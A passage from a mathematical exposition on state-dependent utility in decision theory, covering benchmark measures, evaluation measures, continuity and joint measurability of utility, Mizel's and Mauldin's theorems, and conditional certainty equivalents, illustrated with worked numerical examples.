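which is ordinary expected utility with F as the utility function. Conversely, one can rescale any continuous, strictly increasing utility to run from 0 at a to 1 at b, and it is then the distribution function of a benchmark that is independent of the state.

The householder's benchmark is not independent of the winter. The milder half of winters has measure 0.417, and the benchmark is at most 0.5 with probability 0.375. If the two were independent, the bottom left region would have measure 0.417 × 0.375, or 0.156, instead of 0.177.

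The corresponding axiom is tradeoff consistency, which replaces the sure-thing principle. Suppose that in mild winters, receiving 500 dollars instead of nothing exactly makes up for some loss in the other winters, and that receiving 888 dollars instead of 500 makes up for the same loss. The two improvements are then equally valuable in mild winters, and the axiom requires them to be equally valuable on every other non-null event. For the householder, each is worth about 0.27 in the milder half of winters. In the more severe half, the first is worth 0.30 and the second 0.41, so she violates the axiom.

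Castagnoli and LiCalzi prove that, given strict monotonicity and continuity, a weak order satisfies tradeoff consistency exactly when the benchmark is independent of the state. Their proof covers all acts when there are finitely many states, at least three of them non-null, and simple acts when there are infinitely many states. The result extends to all acts under the stronger continuity conditions below.

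### What stronger continuity adds

Castagnoli and LiCalzi give three theorems for infinitely many states. In each, they assume a strictly monotonic weak order that satisfies the sure-thing principle for simple acts, and three disjoint non-null events.

Theorem 3 adds only simple continuity and gives a finitely additive P that ranks simple acts. The proof starts from the regions under these acts. The union of two such regions is the region under the act that pays the higher of the two amounts in each state, and their intersection is the region under the act that pays the lower. On any event where both original acts are constant, the two new acts make the same two payments, so the values of the new acts have the same sum as the values of the original acts. A standard extension theorem then extends these values to a measure on all finite unions of rectangles.

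Theorem 4 assumes supnorm continuity and extends P to the region under every act. It uses the Jordan extension, which assigns a measure to a region if finite unions of rectangles can approximate it from inside and outside as closely as one likes. For the householder's act f(s) = s, rounding to hundredths shows that the measure lies between 0.461 and 0.473, and the bounds approach 0.467 as the rounding gets finer. Castagnoli and LiCalzi present the extension to every act as an advantage over Wakker and Zank, whose Theorem 11 gives an explicit formula only for simple acts. The advantage is mostly interpretive, since one still has to calculate the region's measure as a limit over simple acts.

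Supnorm continuity excludes, for example, the preferences of the person with the heating bill, who gains an extra unit of utility when a payment covers the bill. In benchmark terms, her target is, with equal probability, the bill itself or an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Simple acts cannot tightly enclose the act that pays exactly the bill, so the Jordan extension does not assign a measure to the region under that act.

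Her example also shows that one direction of Castagnoli and LiCalzi's Theorems 4 and 5 is false as stated. They state both theorems as equivalences and call the step from the measure back to the axioms straightforward, but that step can fail. Her target is an ordinary random variable with a countably additive distribution, and she ranks acts by the probability of reaching it. The act that pays exactly the bill reaches the target with probability 0.75, while acts that pay slightly less reach it with probability of only about 0.25. Her ranking therefore violates both supnorm and pointwise continuity, even though it is based on a benchmark. For a countably additive P, pointwise continuity does follow if, for every act, the benchmark equals the act's payoff with probability zero.

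Theorem 5 assumes pointwise continuity and concludes that P is countably additive. The proof must show that if the region between two simple acts is split into an infinite sequence of such regions, the measures of the pieces sum to the measure of the whole. Castagnoli and LiCalzi observe that in every state, the total height left over after n pieces shrinks to zero as n grows. By pointwise continuity, so does the value of the act whose outcome in each state is a plus this height.

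That argument has a gap, because the act's region lies at the bottom of the rectangle, whereas the leftover regions may lie anywhere. For the householder, the strip of amounts from 0 to 0.1 has measure 0.067, but the equally wide strip from 0.9 to 1 has measure 0.157. The theorem still holds, because one can trim a little from each leftover region so that what remains in each state is a closed set of amounts. Since the pieces eventually cover every point, no amount in any state belongs to all the trimmed regions, and by compactness finitely many of them have no amount in common in that state. The event on which the first n trimmed regions still share an amount therefore shrinks to the empty set as n grows, and its measure tends to zero by pointwise continuity.

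### The benchmark and belief

P also assigns a probability to each event A by itself, namely the measure of A × [a, b]. This is the marginal probability that Castagnoli and LiCalzi consider consistent with the usual reading as belief. If a person's belief has density p and her utility is u, the marginal has a density proportional to

p(s) · (u(s, b) − u(s, a)).

It therefore matches her belief only if going from a to b adds the same amount of utility in every state, except on a set of states to which she gives probability zero.

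Baccelli's Mr. Smith, who would enjoy every dollar half as much without his wife, fails this test. The marginal puts her chance of survival at 2/3, the same mistaken figure that Savage's method produces. His benchmark is nevertheless independent of the operation, because with payments from 0 to 100, every amount in that range is equally likely to be the target whether she lives or dies. His choices therefore look like ordinary expected utility, even though the marginal is not his belief.

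The reading works better for Julia. If she cares only about reaching her target, and cares equally in every state, her utility for x in state s is the probability that the target is at most x. If the target always lies between a and b, this probability rises from 0 to 1 in every state, and the marginal is then her belief. But the theorems apply equally to someone like the householder, who has no target and simply values money, and we can't tell from a person's choices whether she has a target.

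Even for Julia, the target must not exceed the best available payoff. Suppose she thinks a boom and a slump equally likely, but b would fall short of her target with probability 0.1 in a boom and 0.4 in a slump. An act that pays b in a boom and a in a slump then reaches her target with probability 0.45, and the reverse act reaches it with probability 0.30. When these are rescaled to sum to one, the marginal probability of a boom is 0.6, although she believes it is 0.5.

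Castagnoli and LiCalzi acknowledge that restricting payments to a bounded interval is a substantial assumption. Without it, one needs either further axioms that keep utility bounded or a measure whose total may be infinite. The householder's utility has no upper limit, so if payments could be any positive amount, her measure would be infinite and would have no marginal probability to interpret. With payments from 0 to 1, the marginal is the measure that Berton and colleagues use in their continuity proof, which works whether or not that measure is a belief.

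### Measuring the graph of an act

The region under an act makes sense only if outcomes have an order, and its measure grows with the payment only if more is better in every state. Hill's 2010 theorem needs neither assumption, because it measures the graph of the act itself, the set of all pairs (s, f(s)). If ν is the evaluation measure, the value of f is

V(f) = ν({(s, f(s)) : s in S}).

The value of an act that yields x₁ on A₁, x₂ on A₂ and so on is the sum of the terms ν(Aⱼ × {xⱼ}), each of which is the worth of receiving xⱼ on Aⱼ. In an earlier working paper, Hill (2007) called ν a "state-dependent utility" measure and described the result as coming before the separation of probability from utility. The published theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a representation. These conditions do not include Savage's P3 or P4, and the theorem allows the set of outcomes to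 be finite.

Savage's picnic is an example if we count the bathing suit and the tennis racket as outcomes. Let s be the distance from the picnic to the nearest water, between 0 and 1 kilometre. Suppose that on any event A, the suit is worth the integral of 1 − s over A, the racket is worth 0.4 times the length of A, and getting nothing is worth 0. The shopper prefers the suit for certain, worth 0.5, to the racket for certain, worth 0.4. But on the event that the picnic is more than 0.6 kilometres from water, the suit is worth only 0.08 and the racket 0.16, which violates P3. Her best act yields the suit up to 0.6 kilometres and the racket beyond, and is worth 0.58.

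Wakker and Zank's theorems do not cover her preferences, because three separate items do not form a connected space of outcomes and her ranking of the items changes with the state. An evaluation measure allows both, since the worth of the suit on an event does not restrict the worth of the racket there.

She also violates P4, as one can see by comparing what she gains from a better item if the picnic is near water with what she gains if it is far away:

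| Items compared | Gain if s ≤ 0.3 | Gain if s > 0.3 | Share of total gain from s ≤ 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suit instead of nothing | 0.255 | 0.245 | 51% |
| Racket instead of nothing | 0.120 | 0.280 | 30% |
| Suit instead of racket | 0.135 | −0.035 | 135% |

When the alternative to the prize is nothing, she bets that the picnic will be near water if the prize is the suit and far away if it is the racket. The last column applies the formula that gave a marginal probability for money, but with ordinal state dependence the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

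If the suit and the racket were the only outcomes, P4 would hold trivially, because there would be only one pair of prizes, but P3 would still fail. This supports Baccelli's objection to the labels ordinal and cardinal independence, which Hill also uses, because P4 holds without P3 even though the shopper's tastes are ordinary. As Baccelli notes about the ascetic husband, bets can then suggest that an impossible event is more likely than a possible one. The shopper would rather have the racket for certain than have the suit if s is above 0.6 and the racket otherwise, as if s being above 0.6 were less likely than an impossible event.

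With finitely many outcomes, every act is simple, so no act can be like Wakker and Zank's s + 1, whose value is unrelated to the values of the simple acts near it. But one can no longer restore indifference by adjusting a payment slightly, and has to adjust an event instead. For example, the shopper gains 0.055 from receiving the suit instead of the racket when s is at most 0.1, and loses exactly as much from receiving nothing instead of the racket when s is between 0.7 and 0.8375. Such fine adjustments require many events, and Hill's theorem assumes infinitely many states.

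An evaluation measure is no more unique than other additive representations. One can still change its unit, or choose any τ that is additive over events and add τ(A) to ν(A × {x}) for every outcome x.

When outcomes are amounts of money, an evaluation measure for the householder would have to be infinite on the whole set of pairs, though finite on the graph of each act. She values any certain payment between 0.5 and 1 at 0.375 or more, in units where a certain payment of 1 is worth 1. The graphs of these constant acts are infinitely many horizontal lines that never meet, so their measures sum to infinity. The benchmark measure stays finite because it measures the value that each further bit of money adds, and these additions sum to 1.

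Hill describes the representation as no less useful than Savage's for many economic applications. Baccelli agrees that undivided values predict much of what economists want to know. But he calls relying on them a radical response to state-dependent utility, since it gives up on finding beliefs. The three approaches differ mainly in what they require of outcomes:

| | Wakker and Zank | Castagnoli and LiCalzi | Hill |
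| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | Amounts of money, bounded within each act | Amounts between a and b | A set that may be finite |
| Continuity | Supnorm, or pointwise for the integral | Simple, supnorm or pointwise | Closeness of outcomes plays no part if they are finite in number |
| Additivity | Finite, or countable under pointwise continuity | Finite, or countable under pointwise continuity | At least finite |
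| State dependence | Cardinal only | Cardinal only | Ordinal and cardinal |

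## When the utility can be made continuous and jointly measurable

If an act pays a different amount in every state, the integral in Theorem 12 evaluates each state's utility function at a different amount. The resulting utility must be measurable as a function of the state, and no property of a single state's utility function guarantees this.

### An act that follows the jump

In an earlier example, a person's heating bill s is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and her utility for a payment x is x, plus 1 if x covers the bill. We can change this utility so that when x = s, she gains the extra unit only if s belongs to some set N. She still gains it whenever x is greater than s.

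Suppose that N is non-measurable, meaning that it is too irregular to have a length. We can construct such a set by grouping the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, so that two numbers share a group when they differ by a rational number, and letting N contain one number from each group. We then shift N by every rational number in the same interval, subtracting 1 from any result that is 1 or more. The shifted copies do not overlap, and together they fill the interval. If N had a length, every copy would have that same length. But infinitely many equal lengths add up to either zero or infinity, and the interval has length 1.

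For each fixed amount x, her utility is measurable in the state, because the states in which she gains the extra unit are those below x, and possibly x itself, which form an interval. In every state, her utility is strictly increasing in the amount. But an act that pays exactly the bill gives her a utility of s + 1 when s is in N and s when it is not, so integrating her utility would require the length of N.

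Here is how she values four acts under three different rules for a payment that equals the bill:

| When an exact payment earns the extra unit | 500 dollars for certain | 10 dollars less than the bill | Exactly the bill | 10 dollars more than the bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 1.51 |
| Always | 1 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| Only if the bill is in N | 1 | 0.49 | no value | 1.51 |

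No constant act can distinguish the three rules, because a sure payment of x equals the bill in only one state, which has probability zero. No simple act can distinguish them either. Her utility jumps at a different amount in each state, so only an act whose payment varies with that amount can reveal the jump.

The rule in the last row is not jointly measurable. A function u(s, x) is jointly measurable if, for every number c, one can build the set of pairs (s, x) with u(s, x) > c from rectangles by taking complements and countable unions. Each rectangle consists of all pairs with s in a given event and x in a given interval of amounts. Joint measurability ensures that u(s, f(s)) is a measurable function of the state for every act f. The first two rules are jointly measurable. For example, the set of pairs with x > s is the union, over all fractions q, of the rectangles where s < q and x ≥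 q.

In Theorem 12 the integral exists even without joint measurability. Pointwise continuity ensures that the values of simple acts above f and simple acts below f get arbitrarily close, so u(s, f(s)) is measurable in s outside a null event. The preferences of the person with the heating bill violate pointwise continuity, and a gap of one unit remains between those values.

As the first two rows show, a jointly measurable utility can still jump, and a jump can leave a person without a best choice. Suppose an exact payment never earns the extra unit, and she loses 2 units of utility for every unit of money she arranges to receive. In each state she wants to receive slightly more than the bill, but for any such payment, a smaller one that still exceeds the bill would be better. If utility is continuous and she chooses from a closed and bounded range, each state has a best payment. Joint measurability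 then lets her combine these payments into a single act. Berton and colleagues mention this kind of optimization, such as an investor's choice among strategies, as an immediate benefit of their result.

### The theorem

Suppose that the events form a sigma-algebra with at least three disjoint events that are not null, and that a weak order over all bounded acts satisfies strict monotonicity, pointwise continuity and the sure-thing principle. Berton and colleagues prove that there are then a countably additive probability P and a function u(s, x) such that the integral

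∫ u(s, f(s)) dP(s)

represents the preference, and u has these properties:

- It is jointly measurable.
- In every state s, it is continuous and strictly increasing in x, and u(s, 0) = 0.
- For every amount x, the integral of u(s, x) over the states is finite.

Wakker and Zank had shown the converse in their Lemma 27, that every integral of this kind represents a preference that meets the conditions. The theorem thus settles the question they left open. P is again the measure from Theorem 12, so it need not be the person's belief.

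The proof begins with the additive functional V, scaled as before. Only the construction of V requires three events that are not null.

### From fractions to all amounts

For every fraction q, let u(s, q) be a density of V_A(q), as in the proof of Theorem 12. Outside a single null event, u(s, q) increases strictly with q.

The proof also needs utility not to leap upwards immediately above a fraction. Suppose that on some event A of positive probability, the utility of every fraction above q exceeded that of q by at least 1/n. Then for every fraction p > q,

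V_A(p) ≥ V_A(q) + P(A)/n.

But V_A(p) approaches V_A(q) as p falls towards q, so no such event exists. Therefore, outside a null event, the utility of each fraction is the greatest lower bound of the utilities of the larger fractions.

For any other amount x, u(s, x) is defined as the greatest lower bound of u(s, q) over the fractions q above x. On the null event where the densities lack the required properties, u(s, x) = x for every amount x. This utility is strictly increasing in every state. It is also right-continuous, meaning that as an amount falls towards x, its utility falls towards u(s, x). It may still jump as an amount rises towards x.

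This construction already removes the set N from the example. In almost every state, the bill s is not a fraction, and every fraction above it earns the extra unit. The greatest lower bound of these fractions' utilities is s + 1, so an exact payment earns the extra unit too. The construction therefore turns the irregular utility in the last row of the table into the one in the row above.

### Joint measurability by steps

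To show that the new utility is jointly measurable, Berton and colleagues approximate it by step functions. They divide a range of amounts into a grid of equal steps and replace u(s, x) with the utility in state s of the next grid point above x. Between neighbouring grid points, the approximation is the utility of a fixed amount, so it depends only on the state and is measurable in it. Each approximation therefore consists of finitely many jointly measurable pieces.

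The householder's utility, for example, is (x + s·x³)/(1 + s), which gives 0.472 for a payment of 0.6 in state 0.5. With steps of 1/4, the approximation rounds the payment up to 0.75 and gives a utility of 0.641. Steps of 1/16 give 0.498, and steps of 1/64 give 0.482. Right-continuity makes the approximations converge to the true utility for every state and every amount. A limit of jointly measurable functions is jointly measurable, so u is too.

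The same calculation shows what goes wrong with the set N. The approximations round a payment of exactly s up to an amount above the bill, so they always include the extra unit. They converge, but to the utility under which an exact payment always earns that unit.

Since u(s, f(s)) is now measurable for every act f, it has an integral. This integral equals V(f), because one can enclose f between simple acts that pay only fractions, as in the proof of Theorem 12.

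### Catching a jump that moves

The last step is to exclude upward jumps. As with the heating bill, utility might jump at a different amount in every state, so there may be uncountably many amounts to check. Berton and colleagues check them all at once with a single act that pays, in each state, the amount at which utility jumps there.

The act has to pay the amount at which utility jumps, so we must choose one jump in each state. Let j(s) be the smallest amount above −M at which utility in state s jumps by more than 1/n, and let j(s) be infinite if there is no such amount. When such amounts exist, there is a smallest one, because utility rises by only a finite total between −M and any higher amount, so only finitely many jumps in that range can exceed 1/n. We need the threshold 1/n because an increasing function can jump at every fraction and so have no first jump. The lower limit −M is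 also necessary, since large jumps could otherwise occur at arbitrarily low amounts.

Suppose a person gains 0.3 units of utility if a payment covers her heating bill s, and 1 more if it also covers a boiler repair that costs 0.5. For n = 2, only the second jump is large enough to count, so j(s) = s + 0.5. For n = 4, both jumps count, and the first is at j(s) = s.

To serve as a payment, j must be a measurable function of the state. The proof treats the amount as time and the utility in each state as a path of a random process. It then relies on a 2013 paper by A. Sokol for the result that the time of the first jump above a given size is measurable. Because utility is increasing, one can also verify that j is measurable using only fractions. For two fractions a < b, utility jumps by more than 1/n at some amount above a and no higher than b exactly when, for some m, there are fractions p <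 q in the range from a to b, as close together as one likes, whose utilities differ by more than 1/n + 1/m. This requires only countably many comparisons, and the states that pass each comparison form an event, so the states with j(s) below any given amount also form an event.

Now suppose that jumps of more than 1/n occur above −M on an event of positive probability. For a large enough bound, the event B on which j(s) stays below it also has positive probability. Let f equal j(s) on B and 0 elsewhere. This act is bounded and measurable. For each k, let fₖ equal f − 1/k on B and f elsewhere.

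In every state in B, f reaches the jump and fₖ falls just short of it, however large k is. The utilities of the two payments therefore differ by more than 1/n, and so

V(f) − V(fₖ) ≥ P(B)/n for every k.

The right side is positive and does not depend on k. But the acts fₖ converge to f, so V(fₖ) must converge to V(f), which is a contradiction. Jumps of more than 1/n above −M can therefore occur only on a null event. There are countably many pairs of whole numbers n and M, so a single null event contains every state in which utility jumps.

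For the person who also needs a boiler repair, f pays s + 0.5 when n = 2 and has a value of 2.3. The acts that pay slightly less than f are worth 1.3 − 1/k, so their values always stay more than 1 below the value of f. The act f constructed in the argument therefore shows that her preferences are not continuous.

(The last line of the published argument has a harmless slip. It takes the states in which utility is continuous above −M for some M, when it should take those in which this holds for every M. Each of these conditions holds with probability one, so countably many of them hold together with probability one.)

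The final step sets u(s, x) = x in each state where utility is still discontinuous. These states form a null event, so no integral changes. The utility is now continuous and strictly increasing in every state, and the argument by steps shows that it is still jointly measurable.

The result also implies that the utilities Wakker and Zank constructed in 1999 were already continuous in almost every state without any modification, although Wakker and Zank had no proof of this. Outside a null event, any strictly increasing utilities that represent the preference with the same measure, zero and unit agree with the continuous utility at every rational number. An increasing function that agrees with a continuous one at every rational number agrees with it everywhere, so these utilities are continuous there too.

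### What pointwise continuity contributes

The acts fₖ differ from f by at most 1/k in every state, so they converge to it in supnorm. The constant payments used to prove that utility does not jump above a fraction also converge in supnorm, as do the simple acts that enclose f. Supnorm continuity would therefore be enough for these steps. The proof needs pointwise continuity only to make the values V_A(x) countably additive over events, so that densities exist.

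Suppose a preference satisfies the conditions of the additive theorem, with supnorm continuity, and for every amount x the value of receiving x on A is countably additive in A. The proof then yields a continuous utility, and the preference is pointwise continuous by Lemma 27. Given the other axioms, the stronger axiom of pointwise continuity is therefore equivalent to supnorm continuity plus this countable additivity.

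Neither supnorm continuity nor countable additivity implies the other, as two earlier examples show. If the person who thinks every whole number equally likely values money linearly, she satisfies only supnorm continuity. The person with the heating bill satisfies only countable additivity.

### Where the theorem stops

The utility is continuous in the amount but need not be continuous in the state. Someone might value every dollar twice as much whenever the third decimal digit of the winter's severity is odd. Her utility would then change abruptly at a thousand evenly spaced severities, yet her preferences would satisfy every condition. The axioms do not involve closeness between states, and it need not even be defined on the state space. Continuity in the amount also does not guarantee that marginal utility exists, which Karni's definition of risk aversion assumes.

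Berton and colleagues consider only outcomes in money. Wakker and Zank's Theorem 17 extends the integral to other outcomes but does not address the continuity of utility. This gap looks easy to close. If equally ranked outcomes are treated as one, the outcomes in that theorem are ordered like an interval of real numbers. One can then repeat the proof for money, replacing the rational numbers with the theorem's countable set of outcomes and adding any best or worst outcome to that set. Outcomes whose ranking changes with the state, such as baskets of fuel and food, are much harder because they have no common scale on which to look for the first jump in utility.

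If the measure is only finitely additive, the densities that the proof needs may not exist, and continuous utilities may not even give continuous preferences. Suppose someone will draw a whole number n, with every number equally likely, and a person's utility for a payment x ≥ 0 is x + min(nx, 1). This utility is continuous and strictly increasing in x for every n. But for any positive x, nx is at least 1 for all but finitely many n, so receiving x for certain is worth 1 + x, while receiving nothing is worth 0. The value of a certain payment therefore jumps at zero, although utility is continuous in every state. Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem rules this out when the measure is countably additive.

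Finally, the theorem covers only bounded acts. Joint measurability makes u(s, f(s)) measurable even when f is unbounded, so one can ask whether its integral is finite, but the theorem does not show that a person ranks unbounded acts by this integral. Wakker uses truncation-continuity to extend expected utility theory to acts with normally distributed payments, and a similar axiom would be the natural addition here.

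### A theorem from 1969

Mathematicians studied integrals of this kind in work on nonlinear integral equations long before Wakker and Zank asked their question. In that work, one often takes a function x(t), applies a function φ, which may also depend on t, to each value, and integrates the result. If t is a state and x(t) a payment, φ is a state-dependent utility. The function φ is of Carathéodory type if it is continuous in the payment for almost every state and measurable in the state for every payment.

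Mizel (1969), in *Representation of Nonlinear Transformations on Lp Spaces*, characterized the functionals that have this form. For bounded functions on a space with a given finite measure, a functional F is the integral of a Carathéodory function, apart from an added constant, exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. If two functions are never both different from zero, except on a null event, then F of their sum equals the sum of their F-values, up to a constant that is the same for every such pair.
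2. F is uniformly continuous in supnorm on every bounded set of functions.
3. If functions within fixed bounds converge in almost every state, their F-values converge.

If we also require φ to be zero at a payment of zero, it is unique outside a null event. Mizel's conditions do not require more money to be better, so the theorem covers tastes like those of the ascetic husband, who would prefer less money if his wife died.

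Wakker and Zank's functional V clearly meets the first and third conditions, with P as the measure, but it is less obvious that it meets the second. That condition requires that, for acts within fixed bounds, a small change in payments changes the value by only a little, with one limit that holds for all those acts. For the householder's original formula, if all payments lie between 0 and 1, changing them by at most δ changes the value by at most 2.5δ. There is no such limit for the person with the heating bill.

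Neither Mizel nor Wakker and Zank derive the second condition from axioms on preference, but it does follow from them. Suppose that it fails for acts with payments between −M and M. Then there are a positive number ε and, for every n, two acts hₙ and gₙ that never differ by more than 1/n but whose values differ by at least ε. We can assume that gₙ pays at least as much as hₙ in every state. (If not, replace the pair with the acts that pay the higher and the lower of the two amounts in each state. By monotonicity, this cannot reduce the gap in value.)

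The gain from receiving gₙ instead of hₙ on an event A is countably additive in A. It is also at most

ν(A) = V_A(M) − V_A(−M),

the gain from receiving the highest amount instead of the lowest. So it has a density between 0 and 1 with respect to ν. Let c be ε divided by twice the total of ν, and let Eₙ be the event on which this density exceeds c. The states outside Eₙ contribute at most ε/2 to the gain, so ν(Eₙ) must be at least ε/2. Since this holds for every n, the event E of states that belong to infinitely many of the Eₙ also has a measure of at least ε/2.

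For each state s in E, consider only those n for which s belongs to Eₙ. The payments hₙ(s) for these n form a bounded sequence, so let h(s) be its largest limit point. For each k and each s in E, choose the first such n, from k onwards, for which hₙ(s) is within 1/k of h(s). Let Hₖ pay hₙ(s) and Gₖ pay gₙ(s), with both paying 0 outside E. As k grows, Hₖ and Gₖ converge in supnorm to the act that pays h on E and 0 elsewhere, so the difference between their values must tend to zero. But on each part of E where the same n is chosen, the gain from Gₖ over Hₖ has a density greater than c. Summing over these countably many parts gives a difference of at least c·ν(E), which is positive and does not depend on k. This contradiction establishes the second condition.

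Mizel's theorem therefore applies to V and gives a utility that is continuous in almost every state. The same arguments as before show that this utility is strictly increasing outside a null event, that it can be repaired on that event, and that it is jointly measurable. Once Wakker and Zank had their functional, this splicing argument and Mizel's theorem, published thirty years earlier, were enough to answer their question.

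The 2024 proof is still useful. Mizel's published note only sketches the argument, which generalizes a classical result about averages of a function over smaller and smaller intervals. The 2024 proof uses the fact that more money is better, so it needs little more than densities at fractions and one well-chosen act. It also starts from a person's preferences, whereas Mizel starts from a functional and a measure.

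Mizel's theorem also has a version for unbounded functions. It covers all functions whose p-th power has a finite integral in absolute value, for any fixed p of at least 1, if F is continuous in the corresponding norm. When the measure has no atoms, the utilities that fit are those with

|φ(x, t)| ≤ a(t) + b|x|ᵖ

for some constant b and some function a with a finite integral. The householder's x + s·x³ qualifies for p = 3, since its absolute value is at most 1 + 2|x|³. This still leaves out some acts that have a finite value for her. The act that pays 1/√s is worth 4 in her original formula, but the integral of its cube is infinite. Her largest payments come in the mildest winters, when large sums matter least to her, and a condition on payments alone cannot take this into account.

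Berton and colleagues cite two later books that treat the subject more systematically, Appell and Zabrejko's *Nonlinear superposition operators* (1990) and Buttazzo's 1989 monograph on integral representation in the calculus of variations. A superposition operator turns an act f into the function u(s, f(s)).

### Measurable utility for a ranking in each state

The problem of joint measurability also arises in economic models of markets with infinitely many traders. There t stands for a trader instead of a state, and every trader has her own ranking of baskets of goods. Each ranking has a continuous utility, but one has to choose these utilities so that they are jointly measurable in the trader and the basket. Robert Aumann addressed this problem in *Measurable utility and the measurable choice theorem* (1969), and Eugene Wesley returned to it in 1976.

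In *Measurable representations of preference orders*, Mauldin (1983) lets the traders and the baskets each form a complete separable metric space, a class that includes the real line and most spaces that economists use. Each trader t has a nonempty set of available baskets and a continuous, complete and transitive ranking of them. Suppose the triples (t, x, y) for which t finds y at least as good as x form a Borel set, meaning one that can be built from open sets by complements and countable unions. Mauldin proves that some function g(t, x) then represents every trader's ranking, is continuous in x and is jointly measurable. In general, joint measurability requires a somewhat larger family of measurable sets of traders than the Borel sets. But given any probability measure on the traders, g is Borel measurable outside a suitable null set of traders. It can be Borel measurable for all traders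 if each trader's set of available baskets is a countable union of compact sets.

Mauldin's theorem resembles the 2024 theorem but solves a different problem. If outcomes are money and everyone prefers more, g(t, x) = x represents the ranking in every state, and it is continuous and jointly measurable. Mauldin's theorem therefore adds nothing in the cases of the policyholder and the householder, whose tastes differ between states only in the relative sizes of utility differences. The ranking within each state does not determine those sizes, since the cube of g represents the same rankings but could reverse preferences between acts.

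The theorem is informative where the 2024 theorem does not apply, namely when the ranking of outcomes changes with the state. Suppose that at severity s, a basket is exactly as good to the householder as an amount of food

g(s, basket) = food + s·fuel.

Two units of fuel are then better than one unit of food when s is above 1/2, and worse when s is below it. If she is always indifferent between an act that yields baskets and one that yields the equivalent food in every state, her preferences over baskets reduce to preferences over food, and more food is always better. If those preferences meet the conditions of the continuity theorem, they have a continuous, jointly measurable utility w(s, y) for an amount y of food. (The theorem allows negative amounts, but the proof does not need them.) Then

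u(s, basket) = w(s, g(s, basket))

is continuous in the basket and jointly measurable, even though her ranking of baskets changes with the winter.

This construction requires a good that can compensate for any other in every state, and knowledge of how the householder ranks baskets at each severity. Mauldin takes such rankings as given, which is reasonable for traders, who make their own choices, but less reasonable for states. Each severity is null for the householder, so her choices between acts do not depend on how she ranks baskets at exactly that severity. An observer could learn her rankings only on events of positive probability, such as a range of severities, and would have to infer the ranking at a single severity from smaller and smaller ranges around it.

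## Conditional certainty equivalents and later uses

The act f(s) = s pays the householder an amount equal to the severity of the winter, and she finds it as good as 595 dollars for certain. Suppose she will soon learn whether the severity is in the milder or the more severe half of its range. She can then value the act separately for each half. It is worth the same to her as a constant payment of about 0.258, or 258 dollars, in the milder half and 781 dollars in the more severe half.

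These two amounts make up a new act g, which depends only on what she will learn. In general, let G be a sigma-algebra of events, namely those that the person will be able to check. A conditional certainty equivalent of f given G is a bounded act g that is measurable with respect to G and satisfies

(f on A, 0 elsewhere) ~ (g on A, 0 elsewhere) for every event A in G.

If G contains no information, g is the ordinary certainty equivalent, and if G contains every event, g is f. Berton and colleagues call the set of all such acts g the conditional Chisini mean. In 1929 the mathematician Oscar Chisini proposed defining a mean as the solution of an equation. The arithmetic mean, for example, is the number that can replace every number in a list without changing the total.

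### Why the sure-thing principle is needed

Berton and colleagues prove that, for a strictly monotonic and pointwise continuous weak order, every act has a conditional certainty equivalent for every G if and only if the preference satisfies the sure-thing principle. It is enough to check the cases where the person learns only whether a single event has happened. Any two conditional certainty equivalents of the same act differ only on a null event.

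Suppose G tells her only whether A has happened. Let x be the constant for which paying x on A and 0 elsewhere is as good as paying f on A and 0 elsewhere, and let y be the corresponding constant off A. By the sure-thing principle, she is also indifferent between x and f on A when both acts pay f off A, and between y and f off A when both acts pay x on A. So paying x on A and y off A is as good as f. The same replacement works for any finite partition. For infinite information, Berton and colleagues rely on a 2023 theorem by Doldi and Maggis. One way to see why g exists is to consider all the acts that depend only on G and are at most as good as f on every event in G. Apart from null events, one of them is the largest. If f were strictly better than this act on some event in G, one could raise the act slightly on part of that event and keep it in the set, so it would not have been the largest.

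For the converse, suppose she prefers f₁ to f₂ on A when both acts pay h off A. Given whether A has happened, the equivalents of the two acts pay x₁ and x₂ on A and the same amount y off A. The amounts x₁ and x₂ depend only on f₁ and f₂, because they are defined by comparing acts that pay 0 off A. By strict monotonicity, x₁ is larger than x₂. Replacing h with another act k affects only y, so she still prefers f₁.

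Without the principle, a conditional certainty equivalent may not exist, as the man who ranks acts by their average payment plus their smallest payment illustrates. He thinks a mild, an ordinary and a severe winter equally likely. An act that pays 6, 0 and 0 in these winters is worth 2 to him, and so is one that pays 3, 3 and 0, so the only possible equivalent of the payments 6 and 0, given that the winter is not severe, is 3. But if both acts instead pay 2 in a severe winter, the first is worth 2.67 and the second 4.67, so no single amount can replace the payments 6 and 0 in both cases.

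### Average, then invert

If at least three disjoint events are not null, the continuity theorem supplies a probability P and a continuous, jointly measurable utility u(s, x), and there is a formula for g. Let u_G(s, x) be the average utility of a constant payment x given the information in G. Then

g = u_G⁻¹(E[u(s, f(s)) | G]),

where E[· | G] is the average under P given G. One averages the utility of the act, then finds the constant payment with the same average utility.

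Under the householder's measure based on a payment of 1, a constant payment x has an average utility of 0.8x + 0.2x³ in the milder half of winters, and the act f(s) = s has an average utility of 0.21. Solving 0.8x + 0.2x³ = 0.21 gives 0.258. In the more severe half, the equation is (4x + 3x³)/7 = 0.65, which gives 0.781. For an observer who assumes that all severities are equally likely, the equation for the milder half is x + x³/4 = 0.2625, which also gives 0.258. The choice of measure makes P an unreliable guide to her beliefs, but it doesn't affect g because g is defined only by her preferences.

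The formula also covers news that has probability zero. Suppose she will learn only how far the severity is from 1/2, so that she cannot tell 0.3 from 0.7. Under equal likelihood, a constant payment x then has an average utility of x + x³/2 whatever she learns, and the act f(s) = s has an average utility of (1 + s⁴ + (1 − s)⁴)/2. The act's certainty equivalent is 500 dollars if the severity is 1/2, about 544 if it is 0.3 or 0.7, and about 771 if it is 0 or 1. It is highest at the extremes because the act might then pay a large sum in a winter when large sums matter most to her.

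Joint measurability makes u(s, f(s)) a measurable function of the state, so it has an average given G. For each amount x, the average of u(s, x) given G is unique only up to a null event, so choosing it separately for every amount could bring back the problem of badly chosen densities. Berton and colleagues instead obtain the averaged utility u_G by repeating the construction of the continuous utility for V restricted to acts that depend only on G. (G need not contain three non-null events, because V already exists.) The average of u(s, g(s)) given G equals u_G(s, g(s)) when g is a simple act that depends only on G, and continuity extends this equality to all acts that depend only on G.

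Inverting u_G again requires continuity. The average utility of f lies between the average utilities of its lowest and highest possible payments, and because u_G is continuous and strictly increasing, it takes this value at exactly one amount. The inverse is also jointly measurable, so g is measurable with respect to G.

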